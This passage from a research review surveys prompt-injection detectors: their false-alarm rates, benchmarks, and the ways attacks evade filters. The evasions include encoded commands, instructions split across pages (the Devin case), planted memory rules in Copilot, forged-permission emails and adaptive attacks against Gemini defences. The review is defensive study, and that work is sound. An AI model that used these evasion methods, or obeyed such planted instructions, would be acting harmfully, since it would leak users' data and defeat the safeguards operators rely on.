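Older detectors did much worse on the same test. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. With the threshold raised to 0.99988, it flagged about 1% of harmless texts but caught 12.8% of attacks. Meta had reported a 71% catch rate at the same false alarm rate in its own evaluation.

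Another common score, the area under the curve (AUC), can hide these differences. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no product could use. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and another detector, InjecGuard, had 0.765. At an FPR of 1%, however, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%.

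The *PromptShield* figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. They recommend using separate validation data. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. In a sample of 10,000 harmless texts, a rate of 0.05% amounts to five false alarms, so a few unusual texts can shift the threshold.

### Trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, studied one cause of false alarms, which is harmless text containing words such as "ignore" that are common in attacks. They compiled a list of 113 trigger words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts, then having a language model and three people review the results. To build a test set called NotInject, they had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words.

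Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 99.1% of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It caught 97.1% of attacks in a separate test, but that is much less impressive when it flags nearly anything containing such a word. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3% of the harmless sentences, but it caught only 28.3% of the attacks.

To reduce this bias in their own detector, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, then added the texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. A standard method for removing such biases achieved almost the same FPR but lowered the TPR by ten percentage points. The later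 conference paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renamed the detector.

The same model generated the new training texts and the NotInject test sentences using a similar method, so the test may overstate the improvement. The false positive rate on harmless text from two other benchmarks fell less, from 18.6% to 14.3%.

Some newer filters do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a low rate there doesn't show that a filter detects attacks.

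### PIDS-Bench: seven detectors and five stress sets

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on a wider range of difficult text. They trained three of them: a simple model based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Two more, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, were ready-made injection detectors. The last two were Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as broader safety filters.

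Besides an ordinary test set of 3,918 texts, the benchmark has five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks, of which 872 came from public collections of prompts and conversations and the researchers wrote 600
- 405 attacks disguised at the level of individual characters
- 2,297 texts that represent six types of attack more evenly
- 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them attacks
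- 1,998 texts in altered formats, such as inside a data structure or after a prefix that looks like a system prompt

The researchers selected the 872 external texts by subject, such as security or prompt design, regardless of whether a detector flagged them. In 199 of 200 sampled cases, a second reviewer who did not know the original labels agreed with them on whether the text was harmless.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | External harmless texts blocked | Researchers' harmless texts blocked | Reformatted harmless texts blocked |
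|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The DeBERTa detector had the best F1 but blocked almost a third of the external harmless texts, compared with 1.2% of harmless texts in the ordinary test. The reformatted texts were especially difficult because the harmless ones came from the set that already resembled attacks.

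The other stress sets showed different weaknesses. The two small language models the researchers trained caught at least 95% of every type of attack. They caught nearly all the disguised attacks, but their training data had included the same kinds of disguise. In programming texts, DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks. In legal texts, it caught nearly all attacks but also blocked about a quarter of the harmless texts.

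Shire and Kim suspect that training specifically on injections causes much of the over-blocking, because the two broader filters blocked less than the detectors they had trained. But the broader filters also caught fewer than half of the attacks. ProtectAI's detector doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is an injection detector and still blocked the fewest external texts, while catching 85.8% of attacks in the ordinary test.

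### Why no threshold met both targets

Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps on the three detectors they had trained. They wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test while blocking no more than 10% of the external harmless texts. No threshold met both targets. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average blocking rates for the external harmless texts were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

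Changing the threshold didn't help because it only corrects mistakes on borderline texts, and DeBERTa's false alarms had scores far from the threshold. In one training run, it gave 32.1% of the 1,472 harmless texts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Rescaling the scores to make them better estimates of probability didn't help either, because it left their order unchanged.

The best threshold also varied between training runs. Across five runs of DeBERTa that differed only in their random starting point, the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A developer who retrains a detector therefore needs to choose the threshold again.

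### What extra training data repaired

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless texts with security-related language to the training data. DeBERTa went from blocking 48.1% of the researchers' own harmless texts to blocking 0.1%, but its rate on external harmless texts barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT also blocked fewer harmless texts. Its rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the researchers' texts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the external ones, though the second drop was not statistically significant across the five runs.

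Tests with smaller sets of 100, 200 and 300 added texts did not suggest that adding more of the same would help. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added texts, but not much about harmless discussion of security in general. This makes the similarity between Li and Liu's training texts and NotInject more concerning.

Shire and Kim did not test added data that resembled the external texts. Some evidence suggests that closer matching helps. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a detector on examples generated for particular application contexts and report large reductions in both missed attacks and false alarms.

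A product's everyday false positive rate depends on how often its users discuss security or prompts. PIDS-Bench doesn't measure this, so its stress sets do not estimate that rate. Its attacker doesn't adapt to the detector, and all the texts are single English messages. An attack counts as successful if it gets past the detector, whether or not a model would follow it.

### Losing accuracy on unfamiliar data

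Even ordinary text can cause many false alarms if it comes from a source missing from the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained probes on the activations of several models. In the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

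One of the datasets contains harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is large. The second figure is more relevant to the developer of an email assistant.

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies changed average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One removed the information that best identified the dataset, but detection got worse, apparently because some of that information also helps to recognise attacks.

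*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared many detectors on three unfamiliar test sets, and a different detector had the highest F1 on each. The best choice also depended on the permitted false positive rate. On a test set whose harmless half came from NotInject, a word-frequency model had the best F1, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 23.2% of attacks, while DeBERTa caught 35.2%.

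LLM Guard, a toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI's detector, caught 33.3% of attacks on a set of conventional injections at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. On the set with the NotInject sentences, it caught 0.3% at the same FPR and none at 1%. That set has only 339 harmless sentences, so an FPR of 1% allows three false alarms and small differences mean little, but LLM Guard's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

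Long documents can also cause more false alarms. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false positive rates on them for DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and TaskTracker. DataSentinel's own tests found almost no errors, but they used mostly short passages.

Prompted judges have the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, but they often lack an adjustable threshold. If a judge returns only a verdict, the developer has to rewrite the prompt to change the balance. Fomin tried four prompts with the same model as judge. One caught 11% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% at 18.9%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

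### Who bears the cost of a wrong block

False alarms most directly affect users whose harmless requests or documents are blocked. In PIDS-Bench, the blocked texts include the kinds of questions that security staff, developers and teachers ask, so a filter can be least useful to the people who work on defending these systems. When a model refuses a request, the user can sometimes explain or rephrase it in the conversation, but a block in front of the model ends the exchange. If the filter blocks an incoming email, the sender is affected too, perhaps without either the sender or the user knowing.

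At two minutes per alarm, the operator would need more than 330 hours to review the 10,000 alarms in the first example, and about 20 hours to review the 595 alarms.

In principle, an operator can derive the threshold from these costs. If $p$ is the probability that a text contains an attack, blocking it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{block}}$ is the cost of blocking a harmless text and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of letting an attack through. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a wrong block, blocking pays from a probability of about 0.1%. If it costs ten times as much, the probability has to exceed 9%.

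The detector's score can't be used as $p$ without adjusting for how common attacks are. Suppose its scores are accurate probabilities on a test set that is half attacks. In a product where one text in 10,000 is an attack, a text that scores 0.99 has only about a 1% chance of being an attack. Blocking that text makes sense at the first cost ratio but not at the second. A milder response, such as asking the user to approve the next action, makes a false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold.

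### Estimating errors without reading users' text

Operators often can't check a filter's decisions by reading what it blocked, because contracts or privacy rules forbid it. They can still count how often it flags something. If $f$ is the share of all texts that it flags, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{f - \pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{1-\pi} \;\le\; \frac{f}{1-\pi}$$

When attacks are very rare, the flag rate is therefore almost the same as the false positive rate. In the first example, the detector flags 1.01% of all documents, and its false positive rate is 1%. Anthropic measured a flag rate of this kind, about 0.05%, when it tried its latest Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic. But the flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks, and a wave of real attacks would look like a rise in false alarms.

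In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate which individual filter decisions are wrong. They ran three filters on 13 public datasets with known labels and recorded whether each decision was correct. They then trained a second model on these records to predict, from the text and the filter's verdict, the probability that a decision is right. An operator could run this model on live traffic without anyone reading the text.

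The researchers tested the second model on datasets left out of its training. Always trusting the weakest filter would have been right 58% of the time, while the best version of the second model correctly judged 84% of the time whether that filter was right. Versions that gave a probability could also rank the filters' decisions by how doubtful they were. An operator who accepted an error rate of 15% could use the best rankings to keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the decisions and send the rest to a stronger check.

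The probabilities were unreliable. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so Faulkner and colleagues advise against using them to estimate a filter's overall accuracy. Most of the filters' errors in this test were missed attacks. On the only entirely harmless dataset, which is the closest to ordinary traffic, the two best versions of the second model did not improve the weakest filter's results.

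For operators who may not let even a model read the text, the researchers replaced each text with a fingerprint, a string of 3,072 bits made from its embedding with random noise added. This protected privacy better but removed much of the useful information. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the fingerprint version accepted 14.4% of one filter's decisions and less than 2% of the other two filters' decisions.

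## Why attacks get past filters

Detectors score some attacks so low that no usable threshold would catch them. Stopping these attacks takes better training, more context or a more capable filter. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions that affect what a defence has to examine, such as whether the planted text is hidden, split over several documents or related to the user's task. Most of the nine benchmarks the paper analyses consist mainly of attacks that are visible, readable, complete in one piece and unconditional, and 13% of the possible pairs of categories appear in none of the nine. A defence can therefore score well without facing many kinds of attack.

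### Altered wording and unfamiliar formats

An attacker can reword a text without changing its meaning. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. A trained classifier recognises more variants than a list of phrases, but it still learns from a limited set of wordings.

A standard way to harden a classifier is to shift the numerical features of known attacks slightly and train on the results. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out that this method is poorly suited to language, because two sentences can mean the same thing without having similar features. They tried both this method and training on paraphrases written by a language model, and the paraphrases tended to work somewhat better. With both methods, increasing the share of altered attacks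 in the training data often made the detector more secure but moderately reduced the number of tasks completed.

The main model may also understand a language or an encoding that the filter does not. Chang and colleagues describe a public case in which Claude rejected a destructive command written plainly in a PDF but carried out an encoded version. Disguising an attack can also make it easier to detect, since a filter can reject text that has no good reason to be encoded. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained on disguised attacks caught nearly all of them.

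Unfamiliar formats and media cause similar failures. A detector trained on English prose has learned little about spreadsheets or software output, and a text classifier cannot process images. In another public case, an instruction in a spreadsheet cell made a model print a control sequence. The Mac's terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent customer data out in a network request. A filter on tool calls would not have caught this, because the model called no tool.

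### A filter that receives less than the model

Splitting a long page into segments can cut an instruction in two, and an attacker can do the same by spreading an attack over several documents. In a demonstration against the coding agent Devin, instructions on one web page led the agent to start a local server for its files and open a second page, where further instructions led it to make the server public. A filter that scanned each page separately would never have received the whole attack in a single input.

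An attack can also be spread over time. Chang and colleagues describe a document about Albert Einstein that Microsoft's Copilot summarised at the user's request. Copilot then asked whether the summary had helped, and the user's answer triggered an instruction planted in the document to store a malicious rule in Copilot's memory. The rule affected later conversations, when the original document was no longer there to scan. An application may treat such a rule as trusted because it comes from the assistant's memory.

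Detectors such as DataSentinel and MELON test how a model reacts to a text without the user's request. An attacker can evade them by planting an instruction that applies only when the user asks for something specific, since it can stay inactive during the test and take effect later.

Anthropic's paired classifiers had a similar gap when the attacks came from users. Cunningham and colleagues narrowed it by having one classifier examine the prompt and the reply together. Seeing the whole exchange is still not enough if the filter is much weaker than the main model, because a small filter may fail to work out a meaning that the main model can reconstruct in several steps.

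### Attacks that look like ordinary business

The attacks that are hardest to filter don't have to be disguised. OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. Early attacks could be as simple as putting direct orders to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to obey such orders, attackers began to give plausible reasons for them.

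The post's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about new employees. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch such fully developed attacks. It argues that spotting one is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

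OpenAI gives no figures for how often filters miss these attacks, but other researchers have measured something similar. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three detectors gave attack scores of 0.070 or less to a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, for example under company policy. In the other, the sender said that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's two Prompt Guard models had to pick out the emails that claimed permission. The models had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

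The test's design partly explains this result. The researchers excluded the override phrases that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect, and made both versions mention an assistant or an automated reply. The test therefore shows that the classifiers' stated job leaves out a plausible kind of attack, not that they fail at that job.

### What context a filter could be given

The user's request is the most useful addition. If someone asks for a summary of a document, an instruction in it to send a report is material to summarise. If the user asks the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik's detector uses both the request and the surrounding text. It represents sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ as

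$$x_j = \phi(s_j)\;\Vert\;\big[\phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ turns text into an embedding, $q$ is the user's request, $s_{-j}$ is the document without the sentence, and $\Vert$ joins the two parts. The first part describes the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and document together, which indicates whether it belongs there. A classifier scores each sentence, and the application removes those above the threshold. In tests with agents, the detector did better than existing defences on completed tasks, security or both.

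Some filters, such as MELON, also examine what the model does with the text. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the model's response, and treats any action beyond the task as a sign of injection.

Whether a message is an attack can also depend on who sent it. Chang and colleagues note that an email asking for details of a company's plans to go public may be legitimate from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. But a colleague can be dishonest, and an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account.

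Past requests help show what the user has delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models on 300 scenarios in which a user had let the agent handle a certain kind of request from one sender. Without any history, the models carried out 30% to 36% of requests outside that permission. After they had handled some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The study tested agents, not filters, but a filter could use the same history. However, an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could distort what looks normal.

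A filter that has the conversation as context can often stop an attack without detecting the lie. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant has no reason to send employee data anywhere, whether or not the claimed authority exists. OpenAI's comparison therefore applies best to filters that examine only the incoming text. The company reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT leak data fail because the model, which also has this context, refuses.

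### What stays undecidable from the text

A lie matters when the user has delegated a decision that depends on facts. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay any travel refund that the department head has approved, and an email says the head has approved one. The email's wording can be identical whether the claim is true or false, so an assistant that can't check has to treat both cases alike.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a theorem. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant pays after receiving a given set of information, including the results of any checks. If that information is the same in the genuine case and the attack, then

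$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays in the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}} = 1$$

If an assistant can't tell fraudulent payment requests from genuine ones, it pays both at the same rate. The share of fraudulent requests it pays and the share of genuine requests it refuses therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of these error rates must be 50% or more. For example, an assistant that pays only 10% of the fraudulent requests also refuses 90% of the genuine ones.

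The proof is simple because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem does not establish that such a pair of cases exists in every product, or how often one occurs. If the assistant can look up the approval in the finance system, the cases differ and the theorem no longer applies to them. The assistant can also check some claims by asking the user or by requiring cryptographic proof of the sender's identity. The researchers predict, but do not prove, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

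False information can also do harm without any request to act. If a document gives a wrong figure and the user asks for a summary, only an independent source can reveal the error. OpenAI concludes that developers also need to limit what a deceived agent can do.

### Why no program can judge every meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters meant to stop users from getting forbidden output. Such a filter has to judge what a text means or, if the text contains a program, what the program would do. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless.

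Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that judges most everyday programs correctly and refuses the ones it cannot analyse.

Their second result does apply to texts of limited length, but only to filters on the model's replies. Suppose the user can have the model encode its reply in any reversible way, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in code. If the filter must block every text that the user could decode into something forbidden, the set $P$ of permitted replies has only two possible values:

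$$P = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad P = \Sigma^{n}$$

A filter that checks only the model's reply must either block every text up to length $n$ or allow them all. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes, but real models make mistakes. The proof also doesn't cover filters that check the prompt, alone or together with the reply, and the prompt may contain the request for the encoding.

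A user can also get harmful material by asking for harmless parts of it. For example, they might request the components of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assemble them. Each request and reply may be acceptable, and a filter that examines one conversation at a time has no access to the others. Glukhov and colleagues call these "mosaic prompts". The method works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has not revealed a secret recipe, because the user would already need to know the recipe to put the letters in order.

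These results concern what a filter can guarantee in the worst case, so they don't estimate how many real jailbreaks succeed. They also apply only loosely to indirect injection, where the planted request is often for something allowed. But an agent can combine harmless-looking parts from several sources without the user's help, as Devin did.

### Cryptography and the weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about filters that have much less computing power than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

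$$f(n,r) = r^{\,2^{t}} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes and $r$ is a random number. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square the number $t$ times, one step after another, and that extra processors don't help.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a time-lock puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then hides both the encrypted request and the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially built model recovers them, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs for far fewer than $t$ steps can't distinguish this prompt from ordinary ones. The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist and that there are many possible innocent prompts.

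The theorem shows that some models, though not necessarily all, cannot be protected by any such filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with as much computing power as the model, or probes with access to the model's internals. Two further theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for efficient computation, but in both the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret key or a public key of its own. Another extension covers filters that may edit the prompt, but only for kinds of edits that a text watermark could survive.

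Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every possible model. But their theorem doesn't give a failure rate for a particular filter in a particular product, and everyday attackers have easier methods, such as rewording a prompt.

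### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Many explanations of prompt injection say that models fail to separate instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, published at a conference in 2025, turned this idea into a measurement. They treat the model $g$ as a function with one input for instructions and another for data, and define its separation score as

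$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{s,d,x}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the task, $d$ is the data and $x$ is a short extra request called a probe (not the classifier of the same name). $D$ measures how much the model's responses differ when the probe is in the data rather than in the instructions. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero.

The exact score is impossible to compute, so the researchers used probes with recognisable answers. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the response contains the word "murder", the model answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instructions.

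Nine models, all now old, scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to write the test data. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%. However, it also reduced the share of probes they answered when they should have, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

Zverev and colleagues offer a definition and a test, and they caution that their experiments cannot prove that existing methods will never work. The probes are harmless questions in single exchanges, and the researchers put the data in the user's message, although developers train models to obey users. A model with a high score could still be vulnerable to ordinary-looking attacks, such as a false claim of approval, which is not an instruction.

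### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries protect a database because it processes commands and data differently. Processors offer similar protection by marking areas of memory as data that they must not run. A language model has no such mechanism. David C describes detectors, marked text and training as attempts to "overlay" a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He concludes that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection.

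A database can store a customer's comment without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, so the email must influence the output. The user may even want the assistant to act on the email. A developer therefore can't decide in advance to treat all retrieved text as data, the way they can with a value in a database query.

### The case for teaching models the distinction

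Those who expect training to work reply that a model can learn a distinction its design doesn't enforce. Wallace and colleagues made this case in 2024 with their ranking of sources, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reliable ranking a key part of safe deployment. OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Schneier and Raghavan are more doubtful, arguing in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that models struggle with context and judgement, and that resistance will require fundamental advances in AI science.

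Other researchers are changing the model's design. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the model rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so the same word has a different internal form in an email than in an instruction. Attackers can't forge this difference as they can a written marker. The change raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On one set of attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it fell only from 45% to 36%. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a newer design that also tracks where text came from. It kept attack success below 1% for three models, including on kinds of attack absent from their training.

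These designs weaken the claim that models cannot represent the distinction. They still depend on the application to label each source correctly, and a label cannot show whether a colleague's claim is true or what the user has delegated.

Training a model to resist injections can also teach it too simple a rule. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 70B on emails that claimed permission for a reply, when the user had asked only for a summary or something similar. The ordinary model sent a reply 54.0% of the time, and the version trained with SecAlign sent one 88.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the training may have targeted only obvious attack patterns, and they propose training on pairs of cases in which the text looks the same but the user has delegated different things.

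## Tests against attackers who adapt to the filter

Most of the success rates given so far come from static tests, which make a defence look stronger than it is. Its developers usually know the public collections of attacks and may have trained a detector or adjusted a prompt on similar ones. A real attacker can also write another email if the first one fails.

Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Only something easy to replace, such as a key or a random marker, should need to stay secret. The assumption is realistic for many filters because anyone can download a detector such as Prompt Guard and test an email on their own copy.

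The Gemini report shows how misleading a static test can be. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against earlier versions, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when they developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task, compared with 100% for the best attack on Gemini 2.0. The training did help in other cases. Across three kinds of attack and two tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 47 percentage points.

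### Eight defences in front of Gemini 2.0

The same researchers tested eight defences under static and adaptive conditions. In their test task, the user asks Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise a calendar invitation, and text planted in the invitation is meant to make the model copy the user's passport number into the shared event. Three automated methods generated the planted text. Actor-Critic and TAP produce ordinary language and revise it using feedback, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens.

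For the static condition, Shi and colleagues developed the attacks against undefended Gemini and then added the defence. For the adaptive condition, they developed the attacks with the defence in place. They then measured how often each method's best text worked in conversations not used to develop it. With no defence, the three methods succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. The table shows the range from the least to the most successful method.

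| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of attacks | 34–68% | 60–98% |
| Paraphrasing | 18–77% | 5–95% |
| Spotlighting | 13–75% | 65–82% |
| Perplexity filter | 65–100% | 62–75% |
| Self-reflection | 18–44% | 26–66% |
| Classifier comparing the response with the retrieved content | 0–68% | 5–15% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved content | 0–6% | 0–11% |
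| Classifier comparing the response with the user's request | under 1% | 0–3% |

Spotlighting lost much of its effect once attackers adapted to it. The success rate of the Actor-Critic attack rose from 18% to 82%, and that of the Beam Search attack rose from 13% to 65%.

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. In the other eight it did worse, although it had more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the automated methods poor feedback without making the model safer. A real attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer measure of a defence. By that measure, attacks got past the perplexity filter almost every time.

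Three of the defences examine the model's response as well as its input. As a group they let through fewer adaptive attacks than spotlighting or the perplexity filter, but their results varied widely. The classifier that compares the response with the user's request let through at most 3%. The one that compares the response with the retrieved content let through at most 15% of the adaptive attacks, but 68% of one method's static attacks. Self-reflection let through up to 66%. Access to the response is therefore not enough to make a check reliable. The best of the three was the only one that never receives the planted text.

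Unlike the other prompt-level defences, the warning held even adaptive attacks to 11%. It suited this test unusually well because it told the model not to reveal private information, and every attack tried to make the model do so. The researchers think that the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting, with its single extra function call, too closely and may do worse against longer attacks. The warning could also interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private details with someone.

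The warning worked well in combination with training. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning.

None of these attacks needed many resources. Developing a highly successful attack text against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. In a separate experiment, randomly changing characters in one weak attack raised its success rate on new conversations from 4% to 32% within 100 steps.

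### Results that changed with the model

Shi and colleagues got quite different results for several defences in earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5, which used an email task. Spotlighting kept the success rates of all three attack methods at 3% or less on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Self-reflection caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on the two 1.5 models, whereas up to 44% of static attacks got past it on Gemini 2.0. Including examples of attacks in the prompt cut Actor-Critic's success rate from 98% to 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 98% to 89% on 1.5 Flash.

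The change of task may explain part of the difference between model generations. Still, the researchers warn that results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on 2.0, and they advise testing defences again on every new version.

The Gemini 1.5 tests also measured false alarms, using 1,000 spam emails that contained no planted instructions. The classifier that compares the response with the retrieved content wrongly flagged 31.1% of the summaries on Pro and 82.1% on Flash. These rates would make it unusable in an email assistant, however many attacks it stopped. Spam is an especially hard test for this classifier, so its false alarm rate on ordinary mail may be lower. Self-reflection wrongly flagged 2% of the summaries on Pro and none on Flash.

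### Twelve published defences

The Gemini report covers one company's models and one narrow goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

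The team tested defences of tool-using agents on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. A language model proposed planted texts and revised them based on the results, using at most 800 queries per case. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. "Queries" is the median number needed for the first success, among cases where the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Queries | Tasks completed |
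|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| User's request repeated | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor, a Google filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
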